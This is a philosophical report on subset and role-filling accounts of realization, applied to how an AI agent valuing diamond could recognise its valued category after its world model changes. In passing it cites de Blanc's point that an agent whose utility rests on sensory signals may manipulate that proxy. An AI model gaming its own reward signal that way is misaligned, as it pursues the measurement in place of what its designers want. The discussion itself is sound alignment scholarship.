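# Subset, Flat and Dimensioned Accounts of Realization as Tests for Membership in a Valued Category

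## Which microscopic states count as the same valued thing?

A lower-level state realizes a higher-level property when it makes that property present without being identical to it. Nerve cells firing in a certain way make it true that someone is in pain, and carbon atoms in a certain arrangement make it true that a stone is diamond. Philosophers developed accounts of realization mainly to explain how minds depend on brains. The same accounts may bear on a practical question about artificial agents. If an agent values some kind of thing and its picture of the physical world changes, which arrangements of matter should it still count as that kind?

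A stock example in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Chemistry offers a precise way to measure diamond, which is to count the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four others. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give the agent a world model (a representation of what exists and how it behaves) in which carbon atoms are basic items without parts. They also write a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is, and this one counts the carbon atoms bonded to four others. The agent then learns from experiments that atoms have parts, and adopts a better model that contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic carbon atoms. A chemist could easily repair the utility function, because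 what the old model called a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. But the utility function doesn't include that translation, so an agent that applied it literally would conclude that there is no diamond anywhere.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, put the problem in general form. The agent's utility function, $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, takes the states of its old model as inputs, but the agent now believes a new model, $O_1$, whose states have no labels like "carbon" or "diamond". $U$ is undefined on those states, so the agent cannot plan until it has translated $U$ to apply to them.

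De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose job is to keep a region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Defining utility on the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, since those stay the same whatever the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

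He then proposes a way of matching the states of two whole models. The narrower question here is which configurations in the new model belong to "diamond", a valued category, meaning a category in the old model on which the utility function depended. A great many will belong, since no two stones are alike in microscopic detail, and some cases will be hard to classify, such as a stone made of the heavier isotope carbon-14.

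### One property, many realizers

Philosophers use the technical term "realization" for several relations that are not equivalent, as Brian McLaughlin points out in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence* (2024). In *Realization Relations in Metaphysics* (2015), Umut Baysan identifies what these uses share: a thing's having the higher-level property depends on its having the lower-level one, and having the lower-level one necessitates having the higher. The lower-level state is called the realizer. A sufficient condition is not automatically a realizer, because both dependence and necessitation are needed. Being red and square guarantees being red, for example, but nobody would say that a thing is red because it is red and square. Most philosophers also take realization to be transitive, which suits an agent whose model keeps getting more detailed. If some state of nuclei and electrons realizes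 a certain bonding of carbon atoms, and that bonding realizes diamond, then the state of nuclei and electrons realizes diamond too.

A property is multiply realizable if states of different lower-level kinds can realize it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the example of mousetraps, taken from Ned Block and Jerry Fodor. A spring trap and a sheet of glue both catch mice, though they have almost nothing physical in common. Thomas Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) gives memory as a psychological example. Humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus, bees have them in virtue of mushroom bodies, and silicon implants might one day serve the same function. He contrasts memory with water, because everything that is water is H₂O and vice versa.

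Temperature, the quantity that de Blanc's agent has to control, is more troublesome. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. In a plasma it is different again, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports these facts in discussing the debate about reduction in science, and de Blanc does not discuss them. But they suggest that his agent could run into difficulty well before it learned of quantum mechanics. If its programmers had only gases in mind, it is unclear whether a hot solid or a vacuum has what they wanted maintained.

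Philosophers still disagree about how common multiple realization is. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of some ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see, which suggested that two kinds of tissue can realize the same capacity. Sceptics replied, in Polger's summary, that the rewired ferrets saw far worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. A claim of multiple realization requires that the higher-level capacity be the same and that the lower-level states realizing it be different, and the ferrets may not fully meet either condition.

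The dispute is about actual cases, but an agent that can build things must also consider possible ones. When it considers a configuration that nobody has ever made, it needs to know whether making that configuration would count as making diamond.

### Causal powers, and what it is to share one

The accounts of realization discussed here all use the notion of causal powers. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Jessica Wilson, 2024) explains this notion without relying on a theory of what causation ultimately is. To say what powers a property has is to say what having the property contributes, or could contribute under the same laws of nature, to a thing's bringing about some effect in certain circumstances. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, but falls when dropped because it has mass. Wilson argues that even a philosopher who thinks causation is nothing more than regularity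 can accept powers in this sense.

The powers that a property gives a thing depend on the circumstances, including the thing's other properties. *Thoughts on Sydney Shoemaker's Physical Realization* (Jaegwon Kim, 2010) repeats an example from Shoemaker, whose 2007 book *Physical Realization* is a main source for the subset account. Being knife-shaped gives a thing the power to cut butter if it is also made of wood, and the power to cut wood if it is made of steel.

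The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Shoemaker's book *Physical Realization* quotes his distinction between forward-looking causal features, which concern the effects that having a property helps to produce, and backward-looking ones, which concern what can cause a thing to have it. Both can be called powers. Pain has the forward-looking power to make people wince and the backward-looking power to result from tissue damage. Likewise, diamond can scratch glass and can form from carbon under great pressure. Because backward-looking powers concern possible causes, they don't determine how a particular stone actually formed.

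"The same power" can mean the same type or the same token. The string "1 1 2", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains two types of numeral and three tokens, because one type occurs twice. Likewise, if two stones can each scratch glass, there is one power type, which is repeatable, and there are two power tokens, one for each stone's having that power at a time. Two stones never share a power token, so anyone who says that two microscopically different stones have the same power must mean the same type, and must then explain when two tokens belong to one type.

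The same goes for properties and their instances. Hardness is a property, and the hardness of this stone this morning is an instance of it. McLaughlin uses "token feature" to mean an entity's having a feature at or throughout a time, and Michele Paolini Paoletti's *Not So Weak Emergence* (2024) describes token features as particular property-instances. In these terms, a type is multiply realizable if and only if tokens of two or more distinct types could realize its tokens (*Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

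Philosophers disagree about whether realization relates properties or instances. Some hold that it relates properties, because only something repeatable can be multiply realized, and an instance is not repeatable. Shoemaker treats talk of one property realizing another as shorthand for talk about their instances. Baysan suggests that we need not choose, because a property $P$ realizes a property $Q$ if and only if each instance of $P$ realizes an instance of $Q$. Both ways of speaking are useful to an agent, because its utility function refers to a repeatable category, while the things it finds or builds are particular stones.

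### What a test would have to do

An account's realizer set for a property contains all the lower-level states or configurations that qualify, under that account, as realizing the property. In symbols, with $S$ for the configurations possible in the new model, $A$ for the account and $Q$ for the property,

$$R_A(Q) = \{\, s \in S : s \text{ realizes } Q \text{ under } A \,\}.$$

The subscript is there because the accounts may disagree. On the subset account, a realizer has all the property's causal powers, while on the role-filling account it plays the property's causal role. On the dimensioned account, the parts of a thing and their arrangement give the whole its powers. Given a realizer set for diamond, a simple translation would have the agent measure how much of the new model's world falls inside that set.

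If membership in a realizer set is to suffice for having the property, the set's members have to be total realizers, which combine a core realizer with background conditions. In the standard example from philosophy of mind, the core realizer of pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. This stimulation isn't enough on its own, since nobody is in pain when C-fibres are stimulated in a Petri dish. The total realizer also includes conditions such as the kind of organism the fibres are in. For some properties the background includes history, as in Baysan's example of dollar bills, which have to come from the right central bank. Background conditions may add little to the arrangement of the atoms in the case of diamond, but they could add a great deal for an agent that values people or money.

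Listing every microscopic state in the set may be impossible, because there may be infinitely many. A passage that Kim quotes in a 1992 article on multiple realization allows for infinitely many realizers of a single property. Even a short list would have a worse problem, because it gives an agent no reason to include or exclude a configuration that is not on it. Suppose the list contains every configuration that chemists have so far agreed to call diamond, and the agent considers a new one. If the agent excludes it because it is not listed, the exclusion depends merely on who compiled the list and when. If the agent includes it because it resembles the entries, the agent must decide which resemblances matter, since any two configurations resemble each other in some respect.

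Relativizing the list of realizers to species or materials does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the philosopher David Lewis compared the realizers of pain to winning lottery numbers. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" sound inconsistent until one adds "this week" and "last week". In the same way, one physical state can be pain in humans and another can be pain in molluscs. This removes the inconsistency, as Lewis intended. But a number wins because it is drawn, and nobody could work out next week's winner from a list of past winners. A relativized list of realizers likewise leaves out what makes each state a realizer.

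The agent therefore needs a test that gives a reason for grouping the entries together. The three working conditions below for a non-arbitrary test are this report's own, and no author cited here proposes them as a set.

1. The test yields a verdict on new cases, including configurations that nobody had in mind when adopting it.
2. Applying the test does not presuppose the verdict. "A configuration is diamond if it has whatever makes things diamond" fails here. So would Baysan's principle connecting properties with instances, if someone tried to use it as a test. He calls it deliberately circular, because its purpose is to turn one way of speaking into another.
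3. The verdict does not depend on how anyone has labelled the states. If the programmers stored carbon atoms as objects of type 6, renumbering the types throughout the model must not turn diamond into something else. For a test $T$, a model $M$ and any renaming $\pi$, this means $T(M, s) = T(\pi(M), \pi(s))$.

The condition on labels follows de Blanc's first desideratum, that a map between two models should depend only on their structure. De Blanc applies this to maps between whole models, while here it applies to membership in one category. The test therefore has to treat two states alike if swapping them throughout the model would leave the model unchanged.

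These conditions are weak, because a test that admitted every configuration or one that admitted none would meet all of them. Agreement with the clear cases and agreement with what the programmers wanted are separate requirements.

Philosophers developed the accounts of realization to address a different problem. Robert Wilson (2004), in *Realization*, traces the notion to a 1960 paper in which Hilary Putnam compared the mind to a Turing machine, an abstract description of a computer, and the brain to the hardware that runs it, partly to dissolve the mind-body problem. Later philosophers wanted the relation to explain how physical states could necessitate mental ones, and how a pain could make someone wince if a neural state was already causing the wince. Towl, in *The Subset View of Realization*, notes that the subset account, too, usually deals with physical properties realizing mental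 ones. These philosophers agreed that people have pains and tried to explain how pains fit into a physical world, whereas the diamond-making agent starts with a physical world and has to find the diamond in it. Wilson also warns that accounts framed in terms of properties and powers are hard to extend to the realization of objects, functions or processes, any of which an agent might value. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to use the accounts to translate a utility function, and their record in the philosophy of mind is not enough to show that they can do it, so using them that way requires a separate argument.

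## The subset account of realization

On the subset account, C-fibre firing realizes pain in a human being because pain's causal powers are a subset of the firing's. The firing can do whatever pain can do, such as making the person wince and pull away from the source of the damage. It can also do things unrelated to pain. Towl's examples in *The Subset View of Realization* include sending a current into an electrode and making a cell take up a biological tracer. Sydney Shoemaker, Jessica Wilson and Lenny Clapp published versions of this account between 1999 and 2001, and Shoemaker credits Michael Watkins with suggesting the idea to him.

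The account appeals to the diamond-making agent because it gives the agent a reason to count a new configuration as diamond if the configuration can do everything that diamond can do. The strength of that reason depends on what a power is and on which powers the definition compares.

### Shoemaker's definition and conditional powers

Under Shoemaker's 2001 definition, a property X realizes a property Y if and only if every conditional power that Y gives its bearers is among those that X gives them, and X is not a conjunctive property with Y as a conjunct. Pineda and Vicente quote this definition in *Shoemaker’s analysis of realization* and trace how Shoemaker later changed it.

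Gibb, in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization*, explains conditional powers with Shoemaker's example of the knife shape, which gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is made of steel. An object has a power outright (Shoemaker's word is "simpliciter") if it would produce a certain effect in suitable circumstances. A steel knife can cut wood in this sense, but its shape alone does not give it that power. A full list of the powers of being knife-shaped would have to include what the shape contributes in every combination of properties that a knife-shaped thing could have.

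A conditional power has two components, an outright power $p$ and a set $Q$ of further properties on which having $p$ depends. Shoemaker counts two conditional powers as the same only if both components match. For example, being made of steel gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is knife-shaped. Being knife-shaped gives it a different conditional power, the power to cut wood if it is made of steel. Both involve the same outright power, but it depends on a different property in each case.

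Shoemaker assumed that a conjunctive property has all the powers of its conjuncts, so without the clause excluding conjunctions, being red and square would realize being red. He relaxed this exclusion slightly in *Physical Realization* (2007). According to Brian McLaughlin's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Shoemaker allowed a conjunction to realize one of its conjuncts when the other conjunct limits how the first one's powers can be exercised. He wanted scarlet to realize red even if scarlet turned out to be red plus some further light-absorbing property.

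Gibb argues that the assumption behind the clause is false. The property of being knife-shaped and made of butter doesn't give a thing the power to cut wood if made of steel, because nothing can be made of butter and made of steel at once. Shoemaker replied in correspondence that it is still true that if a knife made of butter were also made of steel, it could cut wood. Gibb answers that, on the standard theory of such conditionals, this one is true only because its "if" clause is impossible. For the same reason, it is true that if the knife were also made of steel, it could turn the world invisible. If the truth of such conditionals were enough for having a power, the knife would have indefinitely many absurd powers.

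The difficulty also affects realizers that are not conjunctions. McLaughlin's review gives the example of the belief that it is raining. In humans, this belief leads to taking an umbrella when it occurs with the brain states that realize the wish to stay dry and the belief that umbrellas help. Some other creature might be unable to have those brain states. None of its states could then combine with them, so each lacks one of the belief's conditional powers, and by the definition none realizes the belief. Yet philosophers have just this sort of creature in mind when they call beliefs multiply realizable.

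The same reasoning applies to diamond, though McLaughlin does not discuss materials. Diamond has the power to look blue if it contains boron. A configuration made entirely of carbon cannot contain boron, so on Gibb's reading it lacks one of diamond's conditional powers and does not realize diamond. A complete microscopic description rules out nearly every other property a stone might have had, so hardly any configuration would realize diamond. An agent would need a more lenient way of deciding which powers a configuration has.

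### The realizer set

Suppose that this has been settled and that each property comes with a definite list of powers. Leaving out the clause about conjunctions, the realizer set of a property $M$ is then

$$R(M) = \{\, P : \text{powers}(M) \subseteq \text{powers}(P) \,\}.$$

Here $P$ ranges over the properties that things can have in the agent's new world model. These include being in a particular complete microscopic configuration, so the formula also sorts configurations. It counts $M$ as a realizer of itself, since every set is a subset of itself. Shoemaker avoids this for multiply realizable properties by holding that their powers are a proper subset of each realizer's, so each realizer has at least one additional power.

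In Towl's example, letters stand for powers. Let $M$ have the powers $\{E, F\}$ and let $P_1$ have $\{A, B, C, D, E, F\}$. Then $P_1$ realizes $M$. This report adds two more properties, $P_2$ and $P_3$. If $P_2$ has $\{E, F, G, H\}$, it also realizes $M$, although it shares only $E$ and $F$ with $P_1$. If $P_3$ has $\{E, G\}$, it does not realize $M$, because a realizer must have all of $M$'s powers and $P_3$ lacks $F$.

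$P_1$ and $P_3$ each share exactly two powers with $P_2$, so they resemble it equally closely if resemblance means the number of shared powers. Yet only one of them realizes $M$. $M$'s own powers determine which resemblances matter, so the agent does not have to choose, as it would when extending a list of approved configurations.

Adding a power to $M$ can shrink the realizer set but never enlarge it. Let $M'$ have all the powers of $M$ and one more. Any $P$ that has all the powers of $M'$ also has all the powers of $M$, so $R(M') \subseteq R(M)$. If the new power is $G$, $P_1$ is no longer a realizer but $P_2$ still is.

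If the only power the programmers listed for diamond were the power to scratch glass, sapphire would qualify. Adding the power to burn to carbon dioxide would exclude sapphire, which is an oxide of aluminium. Adding the power to scratch chalk would exclude nothing more, because anything that scratches glass also scratches chalk. Everything would realize a property with no powers, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

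Whether a stone of carbon-14 counts as diamond also depends on the list. The stone is radioactive and can make a Geiger counter click, but an extra power never disqualifies a realizer. But if the list includes the power to go on scratching glass for a million years, the stone probably fails, because half of its carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The formula determines membership once someone has decided what diamond's powers are, but it doesn't help decide what they are.

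### Backward-looking powers, added and withdrawn

The 2001 definition compares only forward-looking powers. Richard Boyd pointed out to Shoemaker that this might not be enough to tell properties apart. Two substances might have all the same effects and still be different, because one results from combining A with B and the other from combining C with D. In 2007 Shoemaker therefore added backward-looking powers, but with the inclusion reversed:

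$$\text{forward}(M) \subseteq \text{forward}(P) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{backward}(P) \subseteq \text{backward}(M).$$

The reversal makes sense for colours. Anything a tomato can cause by being red, it can also cause by being scarlet, so red's forward-looking powers are among scarlet's. But whatever makes a thing scarlet also makes it red, while some causes make things red but not scarlet, so red has more possible causes than scarlet. The same should hold for diamond, which can come about in more ways than any one of its exact configurations.

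McLaughlin objected that, under this definition, having the realizer no longer guarantees having the realized property. Shoemaker then withdrew the addition and, in work published from 2010 on, again defined realization by forward-looking powers alone. He also replied to Boyd that if one substance can be separated into A and B and the other into C and D, the two don't share all their forward-looking powers. If they do share them all, then being made of one is the same property as being made of the other.

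This answer seems adequate for diamond. A mined stone and a laboratory-grown one with the same forward-looking powers would both count, and an agent that wants only diamond has no reason to object. The answer is less convincing for mental categories. Pineda and Vicente report Justin Tiehen's objection that a state which makes someone scream and seek relief is not pain if tickling caused it. They are unsure about that case, since we might well say that the tickled person was in pain. They think the objection is more secure for beliefs and other states that represent something, because what a state represents depends partly on what causes it, or on what should cause it. A list of what beliefs bring about would be of little use to an agent that valued people's having true beliefs.

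### The problem of causal exclusion

Shoemaker's main purpose was to solve a problem about mental causation. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, presents this problem as five claims that cannot all be true. In simplified form they are:

1. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
2. Mental events have effects, including physical ones, and sometimes have them because they are mental.
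3. Every physical effect has a physical cause that was enough to produce it.
4. If an event has two sufficient causes, neither of which caused the other, it is overdetermined.
5. The effects of mental causes are not routinely overdetermined.

Suppose thirst makes someone reach for a glass of water. The third claim implies that some physical state was already enough to move the arm, and the first implies that the thirst is distinct from that state. The reaching then has two sufficient causes, so by the fourth claim it is overdetermined, like the breaking of a window that two rocks hit at the same moment. But it is hard to believe that every deliberate action involves such a coincidence.

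Dualists can avoid the problem by rejecting the third claim, and philosophers who identify thirst with a brain state can reject the first. Shoemaker wanted to keep both, so he argued against the fourth on the grounds that a part does not compete with the whole it belongs to. In his example, a firing squad shoots at Smith, and only Jones's shot hits him. Both the salvo and Jones's shot killed Smith, but nobody would say he was killed twice. Shoemaker had long held that properties are collections of causal powers. On that view, if the powers of thirst are among those of a neural state, thirst is part of the neural state and the two can share their effects. Clapp's version also treats realization as a part-whole relation.

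Critics have used the firing squad example against Shoemaker. Pineda and Vicente explain that, according to Kevin Morris and Paul Audi, the salvo killed Smith because Jones's shot did, so the whole depends on the part. By analogy, the neural state would depend on the thirst. But a physicalist needs the thirst to depend on the neural state, as does anyone who thinks that a thing has its higher-level properties because of its lower-level ones. Pineda and Vicente conclude that inclusion of powers doesn't amount to dependence, and that a subset theorist would need a further principle to establish the dependence. They consider the principle that a set of powers can't occur alone if it is a subset of another property's powers, but find no motivation for it except the wish to save the account.

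This is a serious objection to the subset account as a theory of how minds depend on brains. It matters less for an agent sorting configurations, because the agent could use a reliable test for diamond without knowing whether the diamond or the configuration is more basic.

Another objection is that the account counts the same powers twice. Suppose an object has both $M$ and $P_1$. Each property gives it power $E$, so it seems to have two clusters of powers where there should be one. Towl distinguishes power tokens from power types and replies that the object has a single token of $E$, which belongs to both properties. Jaegwon Kim's principle that a realized property inherits its powers from its realizer supports this reading. This reading also resolves the overdetermination, because only one power is operating.

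Towl argues that $M$ is not superfluous even if $P_1$ already accounts for everything the object does, because $M$ explains why different objects have powers of the same type. One object may have $E$ because of $P_1$ and another because of $P_2$. Each realizer accounts for the power of its own object, but neither explains why the two powers are of the same type. $M$ does, because both objects have it. Sharing a token solves the exclusion problem within a single object, but similarity between objects is a matter of types, so an agent that wants to know whether two stones are both diamond must compare types.

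### Wilson's version

Wilson builds her account on power tokens from the start. Her notion of a power is neutral about what causation is, so she doesn't have to say that properties consist of powers or have their powers necessarily. It is enough for her account that a realized property and its realizer share power tokens. The realized property need not literally be part of its realizer.

Her 2021 book *Metaphysical Emergence* puts this in a schema for what she calls weak emergence, in which a higher-level feature depends on a lower-level one but is still distinct from it and has effects of its own. A token feature $S$ is weakly emergent from a token feature $P$ on a given occasion if and only if it meets two conditions on that occasion:

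1. $S$ depends on $P$ at that time and involves no additional substance. Given the laws of nature, $S$ cannot occur without some base feature such as $P$, and whenever $P$ occurs, a feature of $S$'s type accompanies it.
2. $S$ has at least one token power, and its token powers are some but not all of those that $P$ has.

Since $P$ has a power token that $S$ lacks, they cannot be the same feature. Wilson argues that $S$ can still make a difference of its own, even though it has no power that $P$ lacks, because having fewer powers gives it its own causal profile. For example, a thirsty person would still have reached for the drink if the thirst had had a different physical realizer, so the reaching depended on the thirst rather than on the details of its realization. Wilson contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the higher-level feature has at least one power token that its base lacks.

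The first condition can also replace Shoemaker's clause about conjunctions. Wilson mentions Umut Baysan's suggestion that conjuncts are more fundamental than the conjunctions they form. Being red does not depend on being red and square, so the case fails the first condition.

Wilson's schema describes how two features are related when both are present. The agent knows the microscopic configuration but has to find out whether diamond is present at all. It cannot compare the power tokens of this stone's being diamond with those of its configuration until it knows that the stone is diamond. Wilson did not design the schema as a membership test, and using it as one would presuppose the answer. The agent therefore has to use the version that compares types, as in the formula for $R(M)$.

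### Bennett's criticism and Wilson's reply

Bennett agrees with Wilson that two causes can share an effect without overdetermining it, but doubts that shared powers are the best explanation. On her alternative test, two causes $c_1$ and $c_2$ overdetermine an effect $e$ only if $e$ would still have occurred had $c_1$ happened without $c_2$, and had $c_2$ happened without $c_1$. Neither conditional may be true merely because its "if" clause is impossible. If the neural state guarantees the thirst, it could not have occurred without the thirst. One of the conditionals then has an impossible "if" clause, so the thirst and the neural state do not overdetermine the reaching.

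Wilson's approach looks more explanatory, since it identifies something that the two causes share. Bennett argues that this advantage depends entirely on the numerical identity of power tokens. She shows this by weakening the claim in two ways:

- Suppose that the higher-level feature merely has fewer powers than its base. A rock presumably has fewer powers than a phone of the same size, but someone who throws both at a window can still overdetermine its breaking.
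- Suppose that the higher-level feature's powers are exactly similar to some of the base's powers. Two children who throw indistinguishable rocks in the same way have exactly similar powers at work, and theirs is a standard case of overdetermination.

The subset strategy requires tokens that are literally shared, so token powers must be things that one can count and tell apart. Bennett finds this a heavy commitment for someone who claims to use "power" in a neutral sense. She adds that the strategy does not show that mental features have any effects, because Wilson's definition simply requires them to have at least one power. Bennett grants that she has not shown that Wilson cannot meet the challenge, but she argues that the solution involves more commitments than it appears to.

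In *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) first attacks Bennett's alternative. Suppose two children agree that each will throw only if the other does. In the nearest possible situation in which one of them doesn't throw, neither does the other, and the window doesn't break. Wilson concludes that the children overdetermine the breaking and yet fail Bennett's test. This objection seems to fail, because Bennett's conditionals begin with one child throwing and the other not. In the nearest situation of that kind, one child has broken the agreement and a rock still breaks the window. Wilson objects more convincingly that the truth of such conditionals varies with context, and that some dualists also think physical states necessitate mental ones. Those dualists could use Bennett's test just as well as physicalists can.

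Wilson accepts that the strategy alone does not establish that mental features have effects, and points to the later chapters of her book, which argue for particular cases. Against the main charge, she maintains her claim of neutrality. She argues that even a Humean, who thinks causation is nothing but regularity, can make sense of identical power tokens. For the Humean, a feature has a power if a certain regularity would be instanced when the feature occurs in certain circumstances. Two features can then share a power token when the relevant instances of regularity overlap in their effect and circumstances, and broader patterns of regularity can support the identification. Wilson also corrects Bennett's description of her view. She holds that the two features are both causes and that their contributions to the effect overlap, not that the shared power is a single cause hidden behind two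 apparent ones.

Wilson's reply shows that a Humean can state the identity claim, but it is less helpful for determining when that claim is true. Two rocks that hit one window also share an effect and have nearly the same circumstances, so the broader patterns have to distinguish the rocks from thirst and its realizer. Wilson doesn't spell out how, and Bennett's question about how to individuate power tokens remains at least partly open. An agent that compares the powers of different stones doesn't have to answer that question, because different stones never share a power token, but it will face the corresponding question about types.

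### An argument that does not rely on the exclusion problem

Shoemaker, Wilson and Clapp recommend the subset account largely for what it would explain if true. Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, instead tries to derive the account's central claim, that a realized property's powers are a subset of its realizer's, from two premises that do not involve exclusion.

1. If $P$ realizes $Q$, the laws of nature guarantee that everything that has $P$ also has $Q$.
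2. A property has a causal power $C$ if and only if the laws of nature guarantee that everything that has the property has $C$.

The second premise starts from the observation that, strictly speaking, a knife cuts bread, rather than the property of being knife-shaped. We must therefore explain a property's powers by the powers of the things that have it. Baysan mentions the laws because a simpler version without them fails. Suppose someone destroyed every yellow thing except one mustard bottle. Everything yellow could then squirt mustard, but it would be odd to conclude that yellowness had acquired this power. He also restricts the premise to properties that have some causal powers, since things with a causally idle property might all share a power for some other reason.

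The derivation is short. Let $C$ be any power of $Q$, and write $\Box_N$ for "the laws of nature guarantee that". Then

$$\Box_N \forall x\,(Px \to Qx), \quad \Box_N \forall x\,(Qx \to Cx) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Box_N \forall x\,(Px \to Cx).$$

By the second premise, $C$ is therefore a power of $P$. Baysan's example is pain, which gives people the power to cry. If C-fibre stimulation, with suitable background conditions, guarantees pain, then everything with C-fibre stimulation has the power to cry, so C-fibre stimulation also gives that power.

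Several philosophers reject the conclusion. Paul Noordhof argues that pain could give a robot powers that C-fibre stimulation does not give it. Baysan replies that his own claim concerns only things that have C-fibres to stimulate. Derk Pereboom holds that a realizer's powers constitute those of the realized property without being identical with them, which Baysan regards as an assumption rather than an argument. Carl Gillett denies the first premise, because he thinks that a realizer typically belongs to the parts of a thing, while the property it realizes belongs to the whole. Baysan's argument has no force against someone who understands realization this way.

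The second premise also offers a way round the problem of the blue diamond. Even a stone of pure carbon has the conditional power to look blue if it contains boron. If the laws guarantee that every diamond has this power, they guarantee it for every diamond with the pure-carbon configuration, so that configuration does not lack the power after all. Gibb considers a similar move for the butter knife, which could cut wood if its butter were replaced by steel. She objects that this changes what Shoemaker meant by a property's giving a thing a power, since only the butter knife's shape contributes to the power. This is a good objection to using the move to defend Shoemaker's text, but people designing a test for an agent can adopt Baysan's definition of a power instead.

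If Baysan is right, a configuration that lacks one of diamond's powers does not realize diamond, so the agent may exclude it from $R(M)$. But he explicitly denies the converse, that anything with all of diamond's powers realizes diamond, since a conjunctive property would have the powers of its conjuncts without generally realizing them. The agent therefore still needs an argument for treating the remaining configurations as diamond.

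## The role-filling account of realization

A bicycle combination lock is unlocked when it is in a state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically makes the lock open when gently pulled. We can tell whether a lock is in that state without knowing what is inside it. If we take one apart, we may find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that the lock opens when they are lined up. For locks of this design, being unlocked is having the slots lined up. David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, used this example to explain how pain could turn out to be a state of the brain. The ordinary concept of pain specifies a causal role, made up of pain's typical causes and effects, and science discovers which state plays that role.

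The subset account needs a list of a property's powers but doesn't provide one. On the role-filling account, the list is part of the property's definition. To be in pain is, roughly, to have some property that tissue damage typically causes and that typically makes its bearer wince and groan. Philosophers call this a second-order property, because having it consists in having some other property that meets a condition. With $R$ for the role and $B$ for the set of properties that might play it,

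$$M(x) \iff \exists P \in B\,\big(P(x) \wedge R(P)\big).$$

The realizers of $M$ are the members of $B$ that satisfy $R$. For the diamond-making agent, $B$ would contain the properties that its new world model can describe.

Jaegwon Kim gave the definition roughly this form, but the idea goes back to Putnam's comparison of the mind with a Turing machine. A description of such a machine specifies which internal state follows which input, and leaves open what the states are made of. In the 1970s Jerry Fodor applied the idea to sciences other than physics. He pointed out that monetary exchanges, for example, have hardly anything physical in common. Something can belong to a kind like this because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Polger and Shapiro, in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, say that part of the purpose was to show how such kinds could be physically respectable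 even though they do not appear in physics.

Lewis instead thought that "pain" names the state that plays the role, not the second-order property of having such a state, just as "the colour of my socks" names blue and not the property of being sock-coloured. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he called this disagreement superficial, since both sides recognize the same two properties and differ over which to call pain. The agent can use either vocabulary, but it has to measure the second-order property, because all the members of a category share that property when different states play the role in them.

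### Turning a theory into a role

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explains where roles come from by imagining a detective who assembles everyone in a country house and tells them how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. The listeners have never heard these names before, so they know only what the detective has said about X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of nobody else, the listeners have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

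A scientific theory that introduces new terms works in the same way. The general method, from Lewis (1970), *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, has four steps:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, $T[\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n]$, where the $\tau$s are the terms it introduces. We must already understand every other term in it.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives the formula $T[x_1, \ldots, x_n]$.
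3. Find out what satisfies the formula. Any sequence of entities that does so is a realization of the theory.
4. If exactly one sequence satisfies it, each new term names the entity in the corresponding place.

This also removes an apparent circularity. Pain's role involves other mental states, such as the desire for relief, and their roles may involve pain. But the method defines all the terms at once, and the role of a single term is to occupy its place in a sequence that satisfies the whole theory:

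$$R_i(P) \iff \exists x_1 \ldots x_n\,\big(T[x_1, \ldots, x_n] \wedge x_i = P\big).$$

One of Lewis's examples is a theory that posits hormones and describes them only as substances that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. If biochemists later discover that only certain compounds fit this description, it follows logically that the hormones are those compounds, and nobody has to decide to identify the two for the sake of simplicity.

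The diamond-making agent could follow the same steps, though Lewis was not writing about agents with utility functions. Its old theory might include the claims that carbon atoms can bond to four others, that carbon burns to a gas that turns limewater cloudy, and that diamond is carbon whose atoms are each bonded to four others. The agent replaces "carbon atom", "bond" and "diamond" with variables and looks in its new model for things that satisfy the resulting claims. Nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, fill the role of carbon atoms, and a way of sharing electrons fills the role of bonds, so the agent has worked out the chemist's repair for itself.

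### Near-realization

But the old theory also included the claim that carbon atoms have no parts. Nothing in the new model satisfies that claim together with the others, so strictly speaking the theory has no realization, and the agent again believes there is no diamond.

Lewis allows for such cases. Suppose the detective said that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. The story is true of nobody, but it is very nearly true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and the names should still refer to them. Lewis says that in general a theory's terms should name the members of its nearest realization, provided there is only one nearest realization and it is near enough. He admits that near-realization is hard to analyse. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests replacing the theory with a slightly weaker one, whose exact realizations are the near-realizations of the original. The agent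 could do this by deleting the claim that atoms have no parts.

In the same paper, Lewis asks what happens to a term's meaning when scientists revise the theory that introduced it. If the latest version always defines the term, its meaning keeps changing without anyone noticing. If the original version still defines it, we need near-realizations, because after even the smallest correction we no longer believe that anything satisfies the original exactly. Lewis thought both positions were defensible but had drawbacks, and he did not choose between them. The second looks safer for an agent, because under the first, any revision to the agent's physics could change what it is trying to produce.

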